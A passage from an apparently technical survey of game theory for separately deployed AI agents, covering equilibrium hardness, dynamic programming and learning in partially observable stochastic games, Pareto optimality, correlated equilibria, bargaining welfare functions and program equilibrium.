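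These results are about finding good policies, but finding any equilibrium is also hard. A one-shot game is a POSG with one state and one step, so a method that worked for every POSG would work for every payoff table. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player table with arbitrary payoffs is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that are certain to have a solution. In one such problem, we know the start of one path in a huge network of one-way paths that never branch, and we have to find an end. An end must exist, but walking to it may take exponentially many steps. Researchers know of no polynomial-time method for PPAD-complete problems.

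Hidden information makes an equilibrium even harder to find. If player 2's actions have no effect, player 1's policy in any equilibrium is an optimal solution to a POMDP, so finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as solving that POMDP.

In a game given as a payoff table, a correlated equilibrium is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. A shared random signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player gains by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal. Linear programming finds both in polynomial time. But the agents need the shared signal while they play, so principals who deploy their agents separately would first have to agree on a source for it.

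### What this means for trained agents

A worst-case hardness result rules out a fast method that works for every game, but particular games may still have fast methods. Some equilibria are also easy to find. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, both agents always playing B is an equilibrium that can be found without computation. A trained agent can also be useful to its principal without being optimal.

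These hardness results limit what a developer can promise. No training method can reach the best policies in every game within a reasonable time. Garrido-Merchán explains that more data would not change this, because planning is hard even when the whole model is known. Checking whether two agents are in equilibrium is also hard, because it means solving a POMDP for each of them. A much better policy may still exist for an agent that has stopped improving in training.

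### Building policies backwards

An exact algorithm can still save work by discarding poor plans early. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, in the version by Bernstein and colleagues, does this with policy trees, whose number grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. The algorithm starts from the last step of the game and repeats one operation, the multi-agent dynamic programming operator, for each earlier step:

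1. Extend the trees. For each player, combine every first action with every way of assigning one of the player's surviving trees to each observation. If Q trees have survived, this gives |A| × Q^|O| new ones.
2. Compute values. For each new tree, calculate its expected total reward for every combination of a state and the other players' trees.
3. Prune. Remove a tree if, whatever the player believes about the state and the others' trees, some remaining tree does at least as well. Linear programming can test this by looking for a random mixture of the remaining trees that is at least as good in every combination.
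4. Repeat across players. Once one player has lost some trees, the others have fewer possibilities to consider, so more of their trees may become removable. Stop when no player can lose any more.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two possible signals and a horizon of three, defecting with one step left earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The algorithm therefore discards the tree "cooperate" for each player. With two steps left, each player has only two trees instead of eight, because both must end in defection. Defecting first is again better by 1, so the algorithm keeps only that tree. The same happens with three steps left, so the algorithm builds only two of the 128 possible three-step trees for each player. In Bach or Stravinsky, each action is the best reply when the other player chooses it too, so the algorithm keeps both actions at the last step and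 has to build all eight two-step trees.

Removing a short tree also rules out every longer tree that contains it. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the algorithm, without writing out the whole payoff table, gets the same result as repeatedly deleting from that table the strategies that others match or beat.

The test of the dynamic programming algorithm used the two radio nodes from the policy-tree example. After sending a message, one node has a new message ready with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, a brute-force method that kept every policy tree finished horizon 3 before running out of memory, while the dynamic programming algorithm finished horizon 4. At horizon 4, the algorithm kept about 1 per cent of the policy trees that brute force would have produced.

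This saving extends the feasible horizon only a little. One per cent of the 32,768 four-step trees is about 330. Extending those by one step gives more than 200,000 trees for each node, and each tree needs a value for every combination of state and the other node's tree. With five states, that is over 200 billion values per node before any pruning.

In a common-payoff game, at least one optimal pair of trees survives pruning, so the algorithm solves the game exactly. In other games, it leaves each player with a set of trees and doesn't determine which to use. It may also remove a tree that is part of some equilibrium, because it prunes trees that are no better than others. Pruning only strictly worse trees wouldn't fully prevent this, since a good plan can contain a strictly worse branch that play never reaches, such as an empty threat.

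A principal could run this algorithm alone if it knew the whole model, including the other principal's rewards. But the algorithm prunes some of the other player's trees on the assumption that the other principal won't deploy them, and a badly trained agent may follow a pruned tree anyway.

### Two players with opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses, and all equilibria have the same value. If each principal deploys its part of an equilibrium, each gets at least its equilibrium value even if they computed different equilibria, so they don't need to coordinate on one.

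*On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) uses an imagined planner to find such an equilibrium. The planner writes both players' policies in advance and does not observe play. After fixing the rules for the first few steps, the planner can calculate the probability of each combination of a state and the two players' histories. This distribution is the **occupancy state**. Together with the players' rules for the next step, it determines the next occupancy state. The planner therefore faces a game with a fully known state, although that state is a long list of probabilities and can take infinitely many values.

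Solving this game one step at a time can produce a strategy that the opponent can exploit. *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example much like the guard and the intruder. Suppose the guard secretly picks a door to watch by coin toss, and the intruder then chooses a door. Both doors are equally good for the intruder at that point, so "always left" looks optimal. But a guard who expected this would have watched the left door. Each step's solution therefore has to protect the player against different choices the opponent could have made earlier in the game.

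Delage and colleagues' algorithm, heuristic search value iteration, keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of the game and stores policies that guarantee them. It repeatedly explores a course of play in which both players act on their most optimistic estimates, then works backwards to tighten the bounds. When the bounds at the start of the game are within ε of each other, the stored policies form an ε-equilibrium. Delage and colleagues prove that this happens in finite time, but the time can still grow very rapidly.

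They compared it with linear programming on the whole game tree and with CFR+, which belongs to a family of methods used in strong poker programs. Each method had an hour to bring the gap between the two players' guaranteed payoffs below 1 per cent of the largest possible gap. The table gives the time each method took, or the remaining gap if it did not finish within the hour.

| Game and horizon | Heuristic search | Linear programming | CFR+ |
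|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling Robot, 3 | 4 minutes | 1 second | 13 minutes |
| Recycling Robot, 4 | 4.9% | 13 seconds | 1.5% |
| Recycling Robot, 5 | 10.7% | no result | no result |
| Competitive Tiger, 4 | 4.8% | 14 minutes | no result |

Linear programming was usually much faster until the game became too large for it. These games have only two to four states, so exact solutions are still infeasible for anything like a commercial negotiation.

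Separate deployment is not an obstacle in two-player zero-sum games, but most principals are not in one. For example, two companies negotiating a contract both lose if the talks fail, so their game is not zero-sum. Adding a third player also removes the advantage. Garrido-Merchán notes that finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum table is PPAD-complete.

### Shared information

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) studies games in which the agents share some of what they see and do. Its common-information method separates what every agent knows from what each knows privately, and uses the common information as the state of a new game. In the new game, each agent chooses a **prescription** instead of an action. A prescription is a rule that gives the agent's action for each piece of private information it might hold.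 On a trading platform where past trades are public and stock levels are private, a prescription might be "sell if my stock is high, otherwise wait". We can then solve the new game backwards from the last step.

This approach works only if beliefs based on common information don't depend on the players' policies, an assumption Nayyar and colleagues introduced. Even then, the exact method takes exponential time if agents forget nothing, because the common and private records together must hold the full history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two agents that each have two actions and two observations, the number of possible common records multiplied by the number of possible private records is at least 16⁹, or about 69 billion, at step 10.

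Liu and Zhang therefore keep only recent common information. To limit the resulting error, they require the agents' joint observations to be informative, so that any two different beliefs about the state predict noticeably different observations. A sensor meets this requirement if it shows the true state some fixed fraction of the time and a random one otherwise. For several standard ways of sharing information, such as sharing everything after one step, their method finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, or roughly n^(log n) steps. For n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

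Both conditions are necessary in general. If either is missing, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, including in zero-sum and common-payoff games.

Liu and Zhang illustrate sharing with a fleet of self-driving cars from one company. Rival companies have less reason to let their agents exchange observations, though a public marketplace may reveal many of their actions. When the agents' interests are neither identical nor opposed, the method finds correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, so the agents also need a shared random signal.

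### Informative observations

A developer often doesn't know the probabilities in the game and has to learn them from play. The difficulty then depends on how many episodes an algorithm needs and how much computing time it takes to use them. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) shows how to reduce the number of episodes in "weakly revealing" games, where the agents' combined observations contain some information about the hidden state, even if no single agent's observations are informative alone.

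One learning algorithm keeps every model of the game that explains the data almost as well as the best one. It looks for an equilibrium using optimistic estimates from these models, has the agents play it, and adds the results to the data. For a small number of agents, it finds an approximate Nash equilibrium after a polynomial number of episodes. But computing the equilibrium in each round can still take more than polynomial time.

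The guarantee also assumes self-play, with one algorithm controlling all the agents. A principal can arrange this in a simulator, but not with another company's real agent. Liu and colleagues consider a learner facing an opponent it doesn't control, and compare its reward with the most it could have guaranteed itself. They prove that learning is hard if the learner sees only its own observations and actions. If it also sees the other player's observations and actions after each episode, its average shortfall shrinks to zero. Principals would need to agree to exchange these records after every episode, and the same game would have to repeat many times.

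### Potential games with separate dynamics

A **potential game** has a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's reward whenever that player alone changes its action. The two self-driving cars from the delegation example play such a game. One such function is 7 if both take the motorway, 6 if they split up, and 0 if both take the beachfront road. If both cars are on the beachfront road and one switches to the motorway, its payoff and the function both rise from 0 to 6. If the other car follows, its payoff and the function both rise by 1. Because every switch that improves a car's payoff also raises the function, cars that make such switches one at a time can't return to an earlier pair of routes.

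Jordan and Kamgarpour use this structure for games where each player has its own hidden state, which the others can't affect. Each player follows a fixed policy with some random exploration for many episodes. It then uses its own actions, observations and rewards to estimate which actions are best after each recent stretch of history, and moves its policy a small step towards them. The steps have to be small because players that all switch to their best responses at once may cycle. The players don't communicate, and the resources needed don't grow exponentially with the number of players.

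The theorem states that, with high probability, the policies form an approximate equilibrium in at least one round, and that the time and data needed are quasi-polynomial. It doesn't identify the round, so principals wouldn't know when to stop. The theorem assumes that the game has a potential function, that old information fades, and that every observation has some minimum probability in every state. It also assumes that the policies tried during training reach, often enough, the situations that a best response would reach.

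The amount of data required can be enormous. Suppose the players have two actions, observations with a minimum probability of 0.1, a target error of 0.1, and a horizon of five. Even if we set every other factor in the bound to 1, the bound is about 6 × 10²⁹ episodes per round. The algorithm converged in simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative navigation task, so the bound may be very pessimistic.

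Separate principals would find these conditions hard to meet. All players have to agree in advance on the same algorithm and then learn together, whereas the principals in this model train their agents before the agents meet. The fishing companies fail the condition on dynamics because each one's catch changes the other's stock. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no potential function, which would require the switching player's reward changes to add up to the same total along every route between two outcomes. From both players at B to both at S, the total is −2 if player 1 switches first and 1 if player 2 does.

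### Learning against a moving target

If the other agent's policy is fixed, a learning agent can treat it as part of the environment and use single-agent methods. If both agents learn, each one's environment changes as the other updates its policy. Data from early in training then describe a policy the other agent no longer uses, and a policy that was a good response earlier may now be a poor one.

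Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which this prevents convergence. One learner controls a number x and the other a number y. The first earns xy and the second earns −xy, so the equilibrium is x = y = 0. At each update, both learners change their number by 0.1 times the slope of their own payoff. They circle the equilibrium, and each update multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + 0.1²), about 1.005. Starting from x = y = 1, the distance grows from 1.4 to 3.8 in 200 updates. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. If the learners instead take a trial step and update their original numbers using the slopes there, the distance falls to 0.5 over the same 200 updates.

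The average of past policies sometimes converges even when the current policy doesn't. In fictitious play, each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies, which is the guard-and-intruder game with coins instead of doors. After 20,000 steps, each player had chosen heads 50.25 per cent of the time, close to the equilibrium. But at any moment, each player's policy was a single predictable action that an opponent could beat every time. A principal that deployed the last version from training would get this predictable policy. The principal may not notice the problem from the win rate against the training partner, because that rate can stay flat while both policies keep changing.

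When interests are mixed, no general procedure makes learners converge to a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán cites theorems that rule this out for "uncoupled" learners, each of which adjusts its policy without using the other players' payoffs. A weaker goal is no regret, which means that in the long run an agent does as well on average as it would have by always playing the best single action. If all agents achieve this in a repeated table game, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The correlations in that equilibrium may come from the agents having learned together, which agents from separate training runs haven't done.

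Learners that do settle on an equilibrium may settle on a bad one. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria. Garrido-Merchán calculated what happens if the hunters take turns revising their choice, usually picking the better action but sometimes making a mistake. When mistakes are rare, both hunt hare 99.995 per cent of the time, because hare is the safer choice against a partner who may err. Longer training doesn't help, even though both hunters would get more by hunting stag together.

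## Which outcomes are Pareto optimal, and how can principals choose among them?

Two hunters who both hunt hare are in equilibrium with 3 each, but they would get 4 each by hunting stag together. A policy profile π is **Pareto optimal** if no other profile makes one player better off and none worse off, that is, if there is no profile π′ with

Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every player i, and Vᵢ(π′) > Vᵢ(π) for at least one player.

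The outcome where both hunters hunt hare is not Pareto optimal, because both would do better if they switched together. It is still an equilibrium, because equilibrium requires only that neither hunter can gain by switching alone.

The alternative profiles must consist of policies the agents could follow, each using only its own history. The two rescuers who search for a victim behind one of two doors would do better if they could pool their signals, but their best pair of policies without pooling is still Pareto optimal. In any common-payoff game, the Pareto-optimal profiles are those with the highest common payoff.

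### Equilibrium and Pareto optimality are independent

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.8, two agents that always defect get −10 each. This is an equilibrium but isn't Pareto optimal, because two agents that always cooperate get −5 each.

Always cooperating is Pareto optimal. At each step, the two rewards add up to −2 when both agents cooperate and to −3 or −4 otherwise, so neither principal can get more than −5 in total unless the other gets less. But it isn't an equilibrium, since either principal could deploy an agent that always defects and get 0.

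Two grim triggers with perfect monitoring also cooperate at every step and get −5 each, and they are in equilibrium. Pareto optimality depends only on the payoff profile, so it is the same for grim triggers as for agents that cooperate unconditionally. Whether the agents are in equilibrium also depends on what they would do after moves that never occur.

An outcome can be Pareto optimal without being fair. If player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets −15. This is Pareto optimal because any change that helps player 2 makes player 1 worse off.

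### Which payoffs can two agents reach?

In repeated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, multiplying each value by 1 − γ gives payoffs per step, which are easier to work with. Always meeting at B then gives (4, 1), and always meeting at S gives (2, 2).

Both outcomes, (4, 1) and (2, 2), are Pareto optimal. Player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's is 6 whenever the agents meet, at either concert, and 0 whenever they miss each other, so no profile can average more than 6 on this sum. A profile that improved on either outcome for one principal without making the other worse off would have to average more than 6.

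The one-shot game has another equilibrium, in which player 1 plays B with probability 2/3 and player 2 plays B with probability 1/3. Both actions are then equally good for each player, so neither gains by changing. But the players meet with probability only 4/9, and their expected payoffs are (4/3, 2/3). Both would do better if they always met at the same concert, whichever one it was.

Suppose both agents see the same fair coin, and play B on heads and S on tails. They always meet, and their payoffs average (3, 1.5). The sum is again 6, so this outcome is also Pareto optimal.

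Agents that randomise independently can't reach (3, 1.5) in a single step, just as an agent that forgets its first move can't make its moves over two steps follow a single coin toss. If each agent flips its own fair coin, their expected payoffs are (1.5, 0.75), half of what they get with one shared coin.

Over many steps, a timetable can replace the coin. If the agents alternate, starting with B, and γ = 0.9, the B steps carry 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent, of the total weight, so the payoffs are about (3.05, 1.47). Player 1 does slightly better than with the coin because its favourite concert comes first. The agents have to count the steps but need no signals, and neither can gain by leaving the timetable, because it would miss a concert. When γ is at least 0.5, some timetable achieves each average between (4, 1) and (2, 2), including exactly (3, 1.5), but both agents have to follow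 the same one.

### Correlated equilibrium

The shared coin produces a **correlated equilibrium**, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a joint action a with a known probability μ(a) and privately tells each player its own part. Nobody gains by disobeying if, for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

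where the sum runs over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. With the fair coin, a player that hears "B" knows that the other has also heard "B". Obeying gives player 2 a payoff of 1, and disobeying gives it 0. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which a player's recommendation contains no information about the others'.

Whether players will obey a mediator can depend on whether they decide before or after hearing its recommendation. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which each of two players can stop, which gives both 2, or choose *s* or *ℓ*. If they choose the same letter, both get 0. If they choose different letters, the one with *s* gets 5 and the other gets 1. A mediator who assigns different letters at random gives each player 3 on average, so both would agree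 in advance to obey. But a player told to choose *ℓ* expects only 1 from obeying and would rather stop and get 2. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

The same difficulty arises when play lasts several steps. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis et al., 2026) gives player 1 a choice between leaving with 5/4 and entering a symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, in which player 1 gets 2 at B and 1 at S. If a fair coin selects the concert and player 1 sees the result only after entering, it should enter, because entering is worth 3/2 on average. If the mediator instead hands over a complete policy in advance, player 1 can see from it which concert will come up, and will leave whenever it is S, because 5/4 is more than 1.

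A correlated equilibrium is normal-form if agents receive complete policies and extensive-form if they receive advice at each step. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest the normal-form version for settings such as self-driving cars that receive a full routing policy before departure. The normal-form version also suits principals who can inspect a recommended policy before deploying it.

### Coordination problems and bargaining problems

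Stastny and colleagues call a game a coordination problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players must coordinate to reach one. They classify these games by whether the principals disagree about which equilibrium is best and whether the game is symmetric between them.

| Class | Both play B | Both play S |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination problem | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
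| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a **pure coordination problem**, the principals have identical interests and don't care which equilibrium they reach. They can still end up at different concerts, but neither has a reason to insist on a particular one.

In a **bargaining problem**, the players rank the Pareto-optimal equilibria differently. The problem is symmetric if, for every attainable payoff profile (a, b), (b, a) is also attainable. In the table's symmetric game, letting a shared fair coin pick the equilibrium gives each player 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues regard this as the most reasonable solution because it maximises the total payoff and treats the players equally.

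Without the shared coin, symmetry helps much less. Every finite symmetric game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium, but in this game's symmetric equilibrium each player chooses its favourite concert with probability 0.6. They meet 48 per cent of the time and get 1.2 each, less than either would get if they met at its less preferred concert. Alternating is better, but they have to agree on whose favourite comes first.

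Taken literally, the definition also makes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a symmetric bargaining problem, because the equilibrium in which only player 1 defects, at every fourth step, is Pareto optimal, as is steady cooperation. Stastny and colleagues treat the game as easier because it has one obvious form of cooperation, which is symmetric and needs no coin flip.

In an asymmetric bargaining problem, swapping the players' roles changes the game, so there may be no outcome that obviously treats them alike. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, for example, principal 1 can argue for B because the total payoff is higher, and principal 2 can argue for S because the payoffs are equal.

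### Four welfare functions

A **welfare function** turns such an argument into a rule. It scores payoff profiles, and the principals aim for the profile with the best score. Most such rules need a **disagreement point** (d₁, d₂), which lists what the players get if they fail to agree. In our game this is (0, 0), the result of always going to different concerts. Four rules are common:

- The **utilitarian** function is the sum of the payoffs, V₁ + V₂.
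- The **egalitarian** function is the smaller of the two gains over the disagreement point, V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂. We maximise it among Pareto-optimal profiles.
- The **Nash** function is the product of the gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂).
- The **Kalai–Smorodinsky** function compares each player's gain with the largest gain that player could get. The best profile is the Pareto-optimal one at which both players get the same fraction.

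Suppose the agents meet at B for a share x of the time and at S the rest of the time. The payoffs are (2 + 2x, 2 − x). The sum is 4 + x, which is largest at x = 1. Player 2's payoff never exceeds player 1's, so the egalitarian score is 2 − x, which is largest at x = 0. The product is 4 + 2x − 2x², which is largest at x = 1/2. For the last rule, the largest possible payoffs are 4 and 2, and the fractions (2 + 2x)/4 and (2 − x)/2 are equal at x = 1/2.

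| Welfare function | Both B: (4, 1) | Both S: (2, 2) | Coin toss: (3, 1.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sum | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Egalitarian: smaller gain | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | S |
| Nash: product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | coin toss |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: the two fractions | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.75 | coin toss |

If the agents play once and have no shared coin, the Nash function gives B and S the same score, so principals can't use it to choose between them. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti notes that the usual theory assumes players can mix outcomes in any proportion, which may be unrealistic if they have no correlating device.

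The principals could each calculate the same choice without discussing this particular game if they had already agreed on a welfare function, the disagreement point and a way to break ties. If one deploys a utilitarian agent and the other an egalitarian one, the agents go to different concerts and both principals get nothing.

### What the choice depends on

Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by 5, as if principal 2 had switched to a smaller unit of currency, changes the outcomes to (4, 5) at B and (2, 10) at S. The game is strategically the same, because every best response is still a best response. But the sum is now 9 at B and 12 at S, so the utilitarian choice switches from B to S. The smaller gain is now 4 at B and 2 at S, so the egalitarian choice switches from S to B. The other two choices stay the same, because the coin toss still has the highest product and still gives both players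 75 per cent of their largest possible payoff.

The utilitarian and egalitarian functions therefore make sense only if one unit of payoff means the same for both principals. Profits in the same currency might meet this condition, but the reward scales that two companies happened to use in training probably don't. Because the result depends on the scale of the payoffs, principals also have an incentive to misreport their payoffs. Under a utilitarian rule, for example, principal 2 could get its preferred concert by reporting payoffs five times their true value.

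The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky functions don't need payoffs in a common unit, but their choices depend on the disagreement point. Suppose principal 2 could earn 1 per step elsewhere, so meeting at B would gain it nothing. The Nash choice then moves from the coin toss to S, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves to meeting at B a third of the time, with payoffs of about (2.67, 1.67). Principal 2 would therefore want principal 1 to believe it has such an alternative, even if it doesn't.

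The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice can also depend on outcomes that nobody selects. Suppose the Bach hall closes every other evening, so the agents can meet at B at most half the time. The coin toss is still possible and remains the Nash choice. But player 1's largest possible payoff falls from 4 to 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves to x = 2/7, with payoffs of about (2.57, 1.71).

Raising one player's payoff at an outcome can leave the other player worse off. If player 1's payoff at B rose from 4 to 8, player 2's payoff under the Nash choice would fall from 1.5 to about 1.17. Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai–Smorodinsky function as free of this problem, but here it would also reduce player 2's payoff, to 1.4. It is guaranteed to avoid the problem only when the improvement leaves both players' largest possible payoffs unchanged. The egalitarian choice would remain at S.

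### Outcomes that no impartial rule prefers

Although reasonable welfare functions disagree, they can still rule out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues consider a version of the game in which one concert gives (15, 10) and the other gives (1, 11). Both are Pareto optimal because player 1 does better at the first and player 2 does better at the second. An impartial welfare function gives the same score when the players' payoffs are swapped, so it scores (15, 10) and (10, 15) equally. Both players do better with (10, 15) than with (1, 11). Any impartial function that gives a higher score when both players gain must therefore score (15, 10) higher than (1, 11).

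Mariotti calls this relation Suppes–Sen dominance. It doesn't rank (4, 1) against (2, 2) in the original game, because exchanging the payoffs in (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is still better than (2, 2) for one player and worse for the other.

The argument again assumes that the players' payoffs are in a common unit. If we divided player 1's payoffs by 15, the outcomes would be (1, 10) and about (0.07, 11), and neither would dominate the other. Mariotti proves that, among rules whose choice doesn't depend on the units, only the Nash function guarantees that an arbitrator who doesn't know the right units will never choose a dominated outcome.

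The Kalai–Smorodinsky function can select an outcome that is worse for both players than another attainable outcome with its payoffs exchanged. In Mariotti's example, the attainable payoffs form a region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (5/8, 1) and (9/8, 0). The function selects about (0.78, 0.69). The point (0.725, 0.8) is also attainable, and exchanging its payoffs gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both players.

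### Finding the best correlated equilibrium

Principals who have agreed on a welfare function still have to find policies that maximise it and that nobody wants to abandon. In a one-shot game, linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in polynomial time, because the total payoff and the obedience conditions are both linear in the unknown probabilities μ(a), of which our game has four. Finding the best Nash equilibrium is much harder. Even with two players, deciding whether some Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of at least a given value is NP-complete.

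Cheval and colleagues show that the comparison can reverse when play unfolds over time and players have private information. They ask whether a game tree has an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a threshold. This question is NP-complete for mediators who give advice step by step, and PSPACE-hard for mediators who recommend complete policies at the start, if the number of players isn't fixed. For Nash equilibria with many players, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that lies between NP and PSPACE. Unless that problem is also PSPACE-hard, finding the best mediator of complete policies is harder than finding the best Nash equilibrium.

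Part of the difficulty is writing down the answer. The proof by Cheval and colleagues uses a game of moderate size where, in every best equilibrium, the mediator has to draw from exponentially many policy profiles.

Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm for an easier problem. Their games have a finite horizon and no hidden states, and they look for any approximate equilibrium in complete policies rather than the best one. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, it selects a correlated equilibrium in which a player expects the same payoff whichever action the mediator recommends. It then draws the recommendations for different states independently, so a player that reads its whole policy in advance learns nothing that would make it avoid a state. For a fixed number of players, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is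 the most that any player can gain by disobeying.

This condition can exclude the fairest solution. In the game where player 1 may leave with 5/4, the fair coin fails the condition because player 1 expects 2 after "B" but only 1 after "S", which is less than the 5/4 it would get by leaving. Always recommending B satisfies the condition, but then player 2 never gets its favourite concert.

In *Value-Set Iteration*, Gan and Majumdar (2025) look for the best equilibrium in infinite-horizon games in which players receive advice at each step. They warn against cutting such a game off after a fixed number of steps. In their example, the game continues as long as both players cooperate, and cooperation is an equilibrium with a discount factor of γ = 2/3. If the game has a known last step, however late, both players will defect throughout, as in the three-step Prisoner's Dilemma, and the best equilibrium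 of the original game is lost.

The algorithm starts with too large a set of payoff profiles for each state. In each round, it discards the profiles that no advice could support, given the sets for the states that might come next. After enough rounds, the remaining profiles are close to those that some equilibrium can produce. The mediator then chooses the best of them and works out its advice during play, since a list of advice for every history would be far too long.

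The result is within ε of the best total, and players may gain up to δ by disobeying. For n players, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in (1/(εδ(1 − γ)))^(n + 1). With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the second quantity is a billion. Gan and Majumdar prove that if δ must be zero, even getting within a constant factor of the best total is NP-hard. They also assume that everyone sees the entire history after each step, so the method doesn't cover agents with private observations.

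### One machine for several principals

Principals could avoid coordinating separate agents by sharing one. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies which policies are Pareto optimal for a single machine that serves two people with different beliefs. If their beliefs were the same, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi would imply that the machine should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their payoffs, like the sum with weights 1 and 2 that we used for the concerts.

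Critch's example shows why fixed weights fail when beliefs differ. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

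Critch proves that, after any history h, a Pareto-optimal machine maximises a weighted sum of the expected payoffs. It calculates each person's expected payoff using that person's own beliefs, and the weight on person j is proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations in h, given the actions in h),

where wⱼ is a starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability according to person j. With equal starting weights, a red cake shifts the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting the cake in half scores 20. If the robot faced a series of cakes and both people treated their colours as independent, three red cakes in a row would shift the weights to 729 to 1. The machine favours the interests of whoever predicted its observations better, even if those predictions had nothing to do with anyone's needs.

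The proof treats the starting weights as the probabilities of a hidden coin, flipped once, that decides whether Alice or Bob is right about both the world and what is worth pursuing. The weighted sum is then the expected payoff in an ordinary POMDP, and the machine updates its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent on this principle and observed it settling such bets.

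Critch and Russell (2017) emphasise in *Servant of Many Masters* that Alice and Bob must know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had seen the cake, she should change her prediction instead of betting. Critch adds that Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that serves only Alice can be Pareto optimal, so she and Bob still have to bargain.

There is also a case against counting the bet as an improvement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is acceptable because tastes can't be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, somebody may be mistaken. They count a change as an improvement only if some single belief would make it attractive to everyone. The cake bet fails this test because it is attractive to Alice only if the probability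 of red is above 2/3, and to Bob only if it is below 1/3. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total of 30, whereas sharing would have produced 40.

Even if we accept the bet, separate agents can't simply adopt Critch's rule. Alice and Bob choose the machine's policy together, and the machine then carries it out whoever loses the bet. If each had a robot of their own, Bob could deploy one that claims the cake whatever its colour. The policy they had agreed on would be Pareto optimal by their own beliefs but not an equilibrium, like unconditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch also assumes that the machine can choose between complete policies at random. Two robots would need a shared random signal, such as a coin flip they both observe, to do the same.

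Even honest robots could disagree about the weights, because the weights depend on the history and each robot has its own history. Suppose each robot reads the colour correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. In 9 per cent of cases, each robot would conclude that its own principal had won the bet, and both would claim the cake. In another 9 per cent, each would conclude that the other principal had won, and neither would take it.

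## What difference does it make that the policies are hidden?

Two principals who each deploy an agent for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma should both choose one that defects. If principal 1 swaps a cooperating agent for a defecting one, it gains 1, and the other agent acts as before because it can't see the swap. Both principals therefore get −2, although they would each get −1 if both agents cooperated.

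### Programs that can read each other

The argument for defection fails if each agent is a program that receives the other program's text before it acts. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both principals submit this program, the texts match and each principal gets −1. If principal 1 submits anything else, principal 2's program finds a mismatch and defects, so principal 1 gets −2 at best. Neither principal gains by changing only its own program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of submitting programs. Tennenholtz called this a **program equilibrium**. It holds without a later round in which to punish a defector, because each program's action already depends on the other's text.

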